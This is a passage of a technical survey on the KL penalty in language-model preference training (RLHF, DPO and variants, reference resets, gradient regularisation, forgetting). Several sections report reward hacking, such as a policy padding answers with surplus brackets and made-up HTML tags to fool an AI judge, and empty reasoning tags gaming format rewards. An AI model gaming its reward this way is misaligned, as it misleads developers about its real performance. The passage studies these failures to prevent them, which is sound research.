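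Huang and colleagues give a different reason for resets, based on how quickly training reaches the best responses under a given reward. They construct a problem with a single prompt where the starting model already gives the best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training still needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to get within ε of the maximum reward. Early on, it raises the reward by moving probability to responses that are good but not the best. The best response becomes extremely rare, and because its influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability, training almost stalls.

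A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. β has to be roughly as small as ε to allow a policy within ε of the maximum. At that size, the penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has nearly disappeared. The usual KL direction also penalizes dropping responses only weakly.

Resets allow a large β in every round, which keeps each round's policy close to the last and makes each round easier to solve. If every round reached its optimum, the shortfall in reward after T rounds would be at most

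$$\frac{\beta \log C}{T}$$

where C is the average number of tries that the starting model needs to produce a best response. With C = 1,000 and β = 1, a shortfall of 0.1 takes at most 69 rounds. To get the same guarantee from a single round, β would have to be 0.014. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound when each round is only approximately solved. In a simplified model of training, they show that the number of gradient steps grows as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

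This theory doesn't explain why resets gave higher gold reward in the summarisation runs, where the proxy rewards were similar with and without them. "Best" here means highest-scoring under the given reward. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit that the starting model produces once in a thousand tries, the theory guarantees that training with resets will find it efficiently. Developers want that efficiency when the reward is a reliable mechanical check, but it's a reason for caution when the reward model is faulty.

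### Total drift

The strongest objection to resets is that they remove any fixed limit on how far the policy moves. The final policy's divergence from the original can exceed the sum of the divergences from each round. In the three-round example with A and B, the rounds sum to 0.14 nats, but the final policy is 0.37 nats from the original. In the Gaussian case, the total divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds. With σ = 1 and β = 1, each round moves the policy 0.5 nats from the latest reference, and after ten rounds it is 50 nats from the original.

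A log that records only the penalty will show 0.5 nats throughout. A developer who uses resets should therefore keep a frozen copy of the supervised model and measure the total divergence from it at each checkpoint. This takes some memory and computation, but the measurement needs only a few hundred prompts.

Resetting the reference also builds earlier mistakes into the new baseline. Suppose training has raised the probability of a bizarre response from one in a million to one in a hundred. After a reset, raising it to 10% takes only 2.4β of extra reward, compared with 11.6β from the original reference. In Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's experiments, policies often couldn't recover from such a start. A rule that resets whenever the proxy reward stops rising doesn't check for a decline in quality or reverse it. A developer should therefore evaluate the policy before each reset, using something other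 than the training reward, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if quality has fallen.

The objection that resetting the reference removes the limit on drift is weaker when the developer fixes the number of rounds in advance. Five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same ideal optimum as one round at β = 0.06, so there is still a limit, but it is looser than β = 0.3 suggests. The objection applies fully to open-ended runs, where the number of resets isn't fixed.

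One way to keep both advantages is to use two penalties, a strong one towards the latest reference with coefficient β₁ and a weak one towards the original with coefficient β₀. If the latest reference is the original reweighted by $e^{\lambda_k r}$, the next optimum is the original reweighted by $e^{\lambda_{k+1} r}$, where

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \frac{\beta_1 \lambda_k + 1}{\beta_0 + \beta_1}$$

λ never exceeds 1/β₀, however many rounds there are, so the policy can't move past the optimum for a single fixed reference with coefficient β₀. With β₁ = 0.3 and β₀ = 0.06, λ reaches 84% of its limit after ten rounds. Like the equivalence it builds on, this limit is exact only for ideal optimisation with the correct KL gradient. The method also requires choosing β₀, so the original problem of deciding how far the policy may move remains.

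## The coefficient in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has a β, but no separate KL penalty. It trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model and without generating any text, and β appears inside the loss on each pair. This β only partly controls how near the policy stays to the reference, although developers often treat it as the setting that does so because it comes from the same penalised objective.

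### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

The derivation, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, and this formula gives that implied reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for long responses, but the loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both. Substituting the formula into that loss leaves

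$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Δ is the margin, in nats, by which training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response. Minimising this loss is ordinary classification.

Suppose people prefer A to B in 73% of many comparisons. The loss is lowest when βΔ is 1, so the margin Δ should be 1/β, which is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 10 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β thus allows a bigger change, as in RLHF.

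However, most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single label. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever β is, so the margin depends on how long training lasts and on how updates for one pair affect the others. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, avoids this by using the loss $(\Delta - 1/(2\beta))^2$. At β = 0.1, that loss is lowest at a margin of 5 nats and rises beyond it.

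### β also changes the step size

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start of training Δ is zero, so the size is β/2, and halving β halves the first update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out what this does to the final policy. If training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, the final margin is

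$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For β below 2τ the policy never leaves the reference. The margin is largest at about 4.6τ and shrinks again as β increases further.

Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain gradient descent were consistent with this. The divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the policy hardly moved. The common value of 0.1 is well above the value at which divergence peaks in this setup, so the usual rule that a smaller β means more movement still holds near 0.1. AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use, rescales gradients, which hides much of the effect until β is very small.

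β also makes losses from different runs hard to compare. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a run with half the β and twice the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov found two runs, at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 with different learning rates, whose validation losses were nearly identical. Their divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, after adjustment for length, by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, a similar pair of runs differed in divergence by a factor of about 10.

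Dividing the loss by β makes the first gradient 1/2 at every β without changing the optimum. A developer who sweeps β with the standard loss should also retune the learning rate, and shouldn't choose β by comparing validation losses.

### The same loss at very different divergences

Even with a sensible step size, the DPO loss doesn't determine the divergence, because it covers only the responses in the data. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data say only that A beats B:

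| | A | B | C | Loss at β = 0.1 | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy that favours A | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0102 | 0.489 | 0.63 |
| Policy that favours C | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.9798 | 0.489 | 4.43 |

Both trained policies make A a hundred times as likely as B, so their losses are equal at every β. But one of them rarely gives the preferred response and almost always gives a response that nobody has judged.

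In RLHF, the comparisons would also provide no information about C, but the reward model would still give C a fixed score, and the KL penalty would apply to C as to any other response. The policy that favours C would be optimal only if C's score were 7.8β higher than A's, or 0.78 points at β = 0.1. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities define C's implied reward, so that reward rises as the policy moves towards C, and no part of the loss penalises the move.

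*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence can be infinite even when DPO has learned the rewards almost perfectly. Suppose the reference never writes C, β is 0.1, and the implied rewards of A and B are each 0.01 too low. A and B then have only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of their correct probabilities. The other 10% has to go to C, which makes the divergence infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence is finite but can still be large. If the reference gives C a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the divergence is about 22 nats.

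Their explanation is that a performance guarantee for DPO requires the reference to cover every policy DPO might produce. RLHF with an explicit penalty requires coverage only for policies within a certain divergence from the reference, because its policy can't go further. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's divergence is at most 2R/β, which is 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

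The result shows that RLHF has a restraint that DPO lacks, but this advantage is smaller than it sounds. Coverage can be very poor even when the divergence is only 1 nat, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence isn't enough by itself.

### Adding the missing term with unlabelled prompts

Song and colleagues' remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss:

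$$\text{DPO loss} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples responses to a batch of unlabelled prompts from the current policy, and estimates the penalty's gradient correctly by using their log-ratios in the same way as k1 in the reward. In the three-response example, the policy that favours C now has a total loss 3.8λ higher than the other policy for any positive λ.

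The main experiment used Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These divergences are large for summaries of at most 53 tokens. DPO's 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token, about five times the target Ziegler and colleagues set for descriptive writing. When the team trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also limited drift better than DPO.

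On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO achieved a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but unlike DPO it has to generate text during training. Its summarisation win rates were still below those published for PPO. Its gains over DPO could also have a simpler explanation, that DPO had already passed the divergence at which it performs best. If so, a larger β or an earlier checkpoint might have improved both columns of the table too.

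Chen and colleagues use unlabelled responses differently in their September 2026 extension of comparison-based preference optimisation (ComPO). ComPO is meant for pairs of responses with similar probabilities under the reference, within 3 nats in the experiments. Training on such pairs with DPO can make the preferred response less likely and shift its probability to an unintended response. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

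ComPO doesn't differentiate a loss on these pairs. It tries well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the yes-or-no results into one update direction. In the online version, the current policy also answers unlabelled prompts, and the code averages the log-ratio per token, $\hat d$. This average sets the step size:

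$$\gamma_t = \frac{\gamma}{1 + \rho\,\max\{\hat d - \tau_p,\, 0\}}$$

where $\tau_p$ is a threshold and ρ sets the strength of the damping. With ρ = 10, exceeding the threshold by 0.1 nats per token halves the step. Unlike HyPO's penalty, this never pulls the policy back towards the reference. It only slows further movement, in whatever direction.

| Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
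|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.3% | 11.7% | 38.3% |
| DPO, then ComPO | 16.2% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| With damping | 17.4% | 12.7% | 42.1% |
| With damping and replay of useful batches | 18.6% | 13.1% | 42.6% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. In the team's repeated runs with a different model, this win rate had a standard deviation of nearly 1 point, which is larger than the gain from damping for Llama. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter algorithm, which rejects any update that would exceed a KL budget, but they describe the damped version as a heuristic.

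### A different β for each batch or pair

Other methods keep the DPO loss and vary β within it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *$\beta$-DPO* that the best value depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ. They trained Pythia models on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and on a version of that set in which a small model had written all the rejected replies. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. A larger β helped on the second set, where the gap in quality within each pair was wide.

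Their method, β-DPO, sets β for each batch from the average implied reward margin, M:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

where $M_0$ is a running average of M over earlier batches. With α = 0.5 and $\beta_0$ = 0.1, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above the running average gets a β of 0.12. β-DPO also filters out pairs with extreme margins, which may be too easy to be informative or may have the wrong label. Wu and colleagues considered setting β for each pair but warn that this can make training unstable.

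In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) set β separately for each preference pair. Their method, ε-DPO, tests how the policy would rank a pair if β were slightly lower, at β/(1+ε), or slightly higher, at β/(1−ε). For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, these values are 0.099 and 0.101. Training a policy at each value would be far too slow, so ε-DPO approximates both policies with decoding-time realignment (DeRa), setting λ to 1+ε for the lower β and 1−ε for the higher.

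ε-DPO needs no further passes through either model, because DPO already computes the logits of the policy and the reference. For each of the three values of β, it computes $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$, which measures how strongly the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one. If this difference grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β in that step's loss. If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise β stays the same. The average of the pairs' β values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

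A short calculation shows what this test measures. For small ε, separation improves with a lower β when

$$\Delta > K(y_w) - K(y_l)$$

where $K(y)$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, added up along the response. If responses are a single token long, the two K terms are equal and the condition is simply that Δ is positive. So ε-DPO roughly lowers β on pairs that the policy has already learned to rank and raises it on the rest. Lee and colleagues observed this pattern in trained models, where the pairs that called for a higher β had smaller average margins.

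β-DPO does the opposite, since it raises β when margins are large. Both can be reasonable because β has two effects on the gradient. Raising it increases the factor β but also makes $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ smaller once the policy ranks the pair correctly. The net effect is a larger gradient when βΔ is below about 1.28, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 78%, and a smaller one above that. ε-DPO therefore pushes harder on confusing pairs, while β-DPO eases off on them. If a pair is confusing because its label is wrong, pushing harder is a mistake, and ε-DPO has no way of telling.

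These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. TR-DPO, which moves the reference during training, appears in both its versions:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | not reported |
| TR-DPO, periodic resets | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, gradual updates | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
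| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ε-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.6%, compared with 26.8% for DPO, but its Arena-Hard score of 17.2% was lower than several other DPO variants' scores. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so small differences may come from differences in setup. A separate comparison on a 2-billion-parameter model is more relevant to β. Across four starting values of β, TR-DPO diverged further from the reference policy than ε-DPO did for similar performance.

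ε-DPO has no target divergence, however. If every pair called for a lower β at ε = 0.01, β would halve in about 70 steps, and nothing in the rule would stop it. Larger values of ε made the divergence rise faster during training.

*AdaDPO* (2026) gives each pair two coefficients, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected one. With a shared β, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so it is much larger for the less probable response, usually the rejected one. AdaDPO sets the two coefficients to make the gradients equal. But when the coefficients differ, $\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels, so the loss no longer follows from the penalised objective and neither coefficient is the penalty per nat of divergence.

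### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO policies get worse with too much training, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence from the reference policy increased.

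With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model reached the highest divergences and began to decline almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two methods at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This fits the fixed target margin in IPO's loss. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, so longer answers weren't the only problem.

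Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs predicted a policy's win rate among models of the same size. The team attributes the decline to the gap in the loss that the three-response example illustrates. In a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods made both sequences less likely and moved probability to sequences outside the data.

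Moving probability to unseen responses can be correct. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which B is halfway between A and C in the features that the model uses. Suppose the reference gives each response a probability of one third, and B is preferred to A in the data, where C is unlabelled. Training that makes B about seven times as likely as A also makes C about seven times as likely as B, so C rises to 87% and B falls to 12%. This is correct generalisation if C really is the best response and harmful if it isn't, but the DPO loss is the same in both cases.

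Newer models show the same rise and fall. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, for every model they tried. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. Checkpoints therefore need to be scored by an outside judge, as in RLHF, and the first checkpoint should come well before the end of the first pass.

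Barla and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble called PEPO. They split the preference data into two or three parts, train a DPO-style policy on each, and generate text using the lowest probability that any of the policies gives, so a response that only one policy favours stays rare. With enough members, the win rate levelled off instead of falling. At its best checkpoint, the Llama model trained with PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with its starting point, against 70.7% for χPO, the method with the χ² penalty. The corresponding figures for the Mistral model were 87.2% and 82.8%.

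χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference wrote the responses in the data. Here, as in many public datasets, other models had written them. PEPO's guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but the proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses with no generalisation between them. PEPO also has to run every member of the ensemble to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

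## When developers weaken or drop the penalty

Since 2025, many developers have trained language models on verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer or a passed test, and quite a few have set β to zero. They argue that a mechanical check has fewer errors for the model to exploit than a learned reward model does, that the penalty slows learning, and that the reference policy uses memory.

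Dropping the penalty frees the memory used by the frozen reference model, which is 64 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. The time saving is smaller, because the reference model only processes responses, and generating them takes much longer.

It is less obvious that the penalty slows learning. For an ideal optimiser, a small β hardly matters. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it 99.98% of the time, or 92% with k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO code. Any larger loss of accuracy must come from how a finite training run approaches the optimum. Shah and colleagues did find that a lower β gave higher accuracy in their stable runs on mathematics.

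### Who trains without it

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is an early and influential example of training without a KL penalty. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They argued that a reasoning model can move a long way from its starting point during training, so the restriction "is not necessary". This doesn't quite follow, because the penalty will affect a policy that tends to move far, but the effect could be good or bad.

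DAPO's results also don't show whether removing the KL penalty helps. The team did not test the removal by itself, and five other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. The results do show that a model can become good at mathematics without the penalty.

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also dropped the KL penalty. So did the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, according to Ackermann and colleagues' *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In 2026 the practice spread to agents that use tools. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, all at β = 0. *Terminal-RSI* (October 2026) also trained a 27-billion-parameter terminal agent without a KL term. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty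 to speed up improvement, according to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends varying the strength of the KL penalty by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The same training stage covers general requests, for which a reward model scores responses against written criteria. A stronger penalty would make sense there because the reward model can make errors, but DeepSeek presents its advice as practical experience and does not give this reason.

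Accounts conflict on whether Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was trained with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept the penalty, but Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Huang and colleagues found, in their paper on reference resets, that each round of Kimi's training measures log-ratios from the latest policy, which makes sense of both descriptions. K2 therefore has a restraint that resembles a KL penalty, but no fixed reference to limit its total drift.

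The restraint also only approximates a KL penalty, because Kimi's loss uses the average reward in place of the exact formula's per-prompt constant. For responses A and B at β = 0.455, a model that exactly minimises this loss gives A 85% of the time, compared with 90% under an exact KL penalty.

### Three different reasons to keep it

A developer might keep the penalty because the reward has errors, because the model could forget other abilities, or because training could collapse. Evidence about one of these reasons says little about the others:

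| Reason to keep the penalty | What would support keeping it | What would support dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | True quality is higher with the penalty, even when each run stops at its best checkpoint | Repairing the reward or stopping earlier does as well |
| Forgetting | Other skills survive better at the same score on the new task | Runs without the penalty retain as much, or mixing in old data retains more |
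| Instability | Runs collapse without the penalty and survive with it, across several seeds | Fixing the cause of the collapse works without lowering the reward |

A high score on the training task, which is what most recipes report, bears on only part of this table.

### Errors in verifiable rewards

Mechanical checks can be badly wrong. Ivison and colleagues generated 14,601 terminal tasks for TMax, each with automatic tests, and had GPT-5.6 Sol inspect them. It judged that the tests were too weak to ensure a correct solution in 76.4% of the tasks and that another 10.9% gave away the answer. It found only 7.7% free of problems.

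The team then had the same model repair the tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 59.8% when trained on the unrepaired set, with a standard error of about 2 points on each. This result can support either side of the debate over the KL penalty, since the checks had many errors to exploit, but fixing them helped without any penalty.

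*DAPO* reduced a different kind of error by rewriting its problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the new problem is $a + b + c$. A program can easily check an integer, although a response with the wrong values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can still give the right sum.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with two kinds of reward on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as the judge. It saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Both versions gave extra points for following a required format. These are the accuracies on test questions:

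| | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | AI judge, 0.5B policy | AI judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The figures for the trained 0.5-billion-parameter policies are averages over three seeds, and those for the larger policy come from single runs. The starting scores are probably so low partly because the models did not yet follow the required format.

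With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and barely affected the larger one's. The penalty must have hurt by slowing or misdirecting training, because the optimal policy under the penalty would still score well. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and a β of 0.05, that policy would almost always be right, even on a problem that the reference solves 3% of the time. The team also took β from earlier experiments with reward models and did not tune it for mathematics, so a smaller value might have done less harm.

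Without a penalty, a policy can learn to exploit an AI judge. In the 0.5-billion-parameter run, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to fill its responses with surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge scored these responses highly even when the answers were wrong. The judge's prompt used tags to separate the problem, the response and the correct solution, so the extra tags may have caused it to mix up these parts. Something similar probably happened to the larger policy, which finished far below its starting accuracy.

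That larger policy reached 55.5% with the KL penalty and 1.9% without it. This is strong evidence that the penalty can prevent a catastrophic exploit, though it comes from one run with the penalty and one without. The penalty did not make the judge reliable, since the same policy reached 72.4% with the rule. For the smaller policy, the gap between 20.7% and 24.2% could be noise.

The rule-based reward was also flawed, because it gave up to 3 points for perfect formatting and only 2 for a correct answer. Each check was mechanical and hard to fool, but the total score still misrepresented what the developers wanted. Without regularisation, the smaller policy earned more for formatting but was less accurate than with the team's alternative method.

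*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a similar problem with format rewards in models trained to answer questions about space from visual input. Some responses contained the required reasoning tags with nothing between them. When the team added a reward for length, the policy produced more pairs of tags instead of more reasoning.

Ackermann and colleagues also trained with learned reward models on AlpacaFarm, the collection of general instructions. They stopped each run early according to its win rate on the training prompts:

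| Policy | Supervised only | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every model size, even though the unpenalised runs also stopped early. This is evidence against the view, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments had supported, that the penalty is only a form of early stopping. The comparison slightly favours the penalty because the team searched over several values of β, and an unpenalised run has no coefficient to search over. But luck in that search is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 9 points for the largest model.

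### Gradient regularisation as a replacement

Ackermann and colleagues' alternative to the KL penalty puts no limit on the distance from the reference. It penalises the size of the gradient instead:

$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where φ stands for the policy's weights, J is the expected reward, and γ sets the strength. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, which the team believes are often the reward model's mistakes. Consider two peaks, one with a curvature of 1 and the other with a curvature of 100. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the squared gradient is 0.01 for the flat peak and 100 for the sharp one. Because training is noisy and rarely sits exactly at the top, the sharp peak incurs a much larger penalty.

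The gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. The code approximates them by computing the ordinary gradient, moving the weights a tiny distance along it, and computing the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the move, gives the correction. The method does not use a reference policy. In the experiments on MATH, it raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

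Gradient regularisation did best for every policy in both tables above, whichever reward the team used. With the AI judge, it doubled the smaller policy's accuracy. In the unregularised run, the gradient grew as the exploit began, so a developer could monitor its size as a warning sign that takes little compute. A better judge also helped. Training with regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes and reached about the same accuracy as 88 minutes of training with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularisation.

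None of the MATH runs used a KL penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 57.6% accuracy with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without it. On the hardest fifth of the questions, accuracy reached 16.2% with regularisation. Without it, accuracy on those questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept rising slightly. The team calls this decline a form of reward hacking, but the reward may have scored every answer correctly, so the cause may just be interference between easy and hard questions.

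The results for gradient regularisation call for caution. In the mathematics experiments, it ran at a higher learning rate than the KL penalty, and the team tried more than one learning rate for it but not for the penalty. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three repetitions of the AlpacaFarm experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but reference resets did better when the reward model was most accurate.

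The method was also sensitive to γ in a single-seed summarisation test with Pythia 1B, where scores were between 48% and 58% as γ varied by a factor of about 30. If these scores are win rates, as in the main summarisation experiment, even the best was below the 62% that the ordinary KL penalty achieved there, although the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

The paper also notes that gradient regularisation could steer the policy towards a broad, flat region where the reward is wrong, and a small gradient would then be falsely reassuring. It adds that the theory assumes similar responses deserve similar rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Because the method allows unlimited divergence from the starting model, it also has no direct way to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure.

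### Forgetting

At β = 0, the training objective doesn't include the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this allows catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while training on something new. A reliable reward doesn't prevent this, because it measures only performance on the new task.

Reinforcement learning itself tends to limit how far a model drifts, however. *RL's Razor*, a paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that Lambert summarises, found that among policies that do equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the starting model. The amount a model forgot closely followed KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned one, with an R² of 0.96. In an ablation, the advantage over supervised fine-tuning came from training on the policy's own responses, while learning from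 bad responses as well as good ones had no discernible effect.

*Sparse but Critical* compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Even without a KL penalty, DAPO substantially changed the next-token probabilities at far fewer positions than supervised fine-tuning did.

*RL's Razor* measured the divergence on prompts from the new task, so a developer can predict forgetting without testing every old skill. But a close correlation between divergence and forgetting doesn't prove that penalising the divergence would prevent forgetting. The paper also measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, and the direction matters.

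*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from August, tested penalties in both directions. The team trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, with a reward model scoring the chat responses. They also proposed a penalty called CoKL, which compares the policy with the reference only on correct responses. The divergence from the reference splits into three parts:

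$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^{+}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{-}_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^{-})$$

Here q and p are the probabilities that the reference and the policy answer correctly, and the first term compares only these two probabilities. A plus sign marks the distribution among correct responses, and a minus sign marks the distribution among incorrect ones. The ordinary penalty discourages changes in all three parts, including an improvement in accuracy. CoKL keeps only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^{+})$.

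Suppose the reference solves a problem by one method 20% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. A policy that uses the two methods 60% and 30% of the time keeps the same ratio between them, so its CoKL penalty is zero, even though its KL divergence from the reference in the usual RLHF direction is 0.79 nats.

To compute CoKL, developers have the reference model answer a separate set of prompts and use a checker to keep only the correct answers. Training then raises the probability of those answers and lowers the probability of the policy's own correct answers by a matching amount. Lowering the latter keeps the penalty from also rewarding accuracy.

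In the results, a mathematics score of 100 means that the model kept all its ability from before chat training, and 0 means that it lost as much as the run with no penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score of the run with no penalty:

| | 0.6B: maths, chat | 1.7B: maths, chat | 4B: maths, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in RLHF | 68, 85 | 26, 102 | −340, 78 |
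| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 71, 93 | 73, 98 | 45, 102 |
| Replay of the reference's correct answers | 74, 95 | 73, 98 | 43, 104 |
| CoKL | 72, 101 | 75, 101 | 46, 104 |
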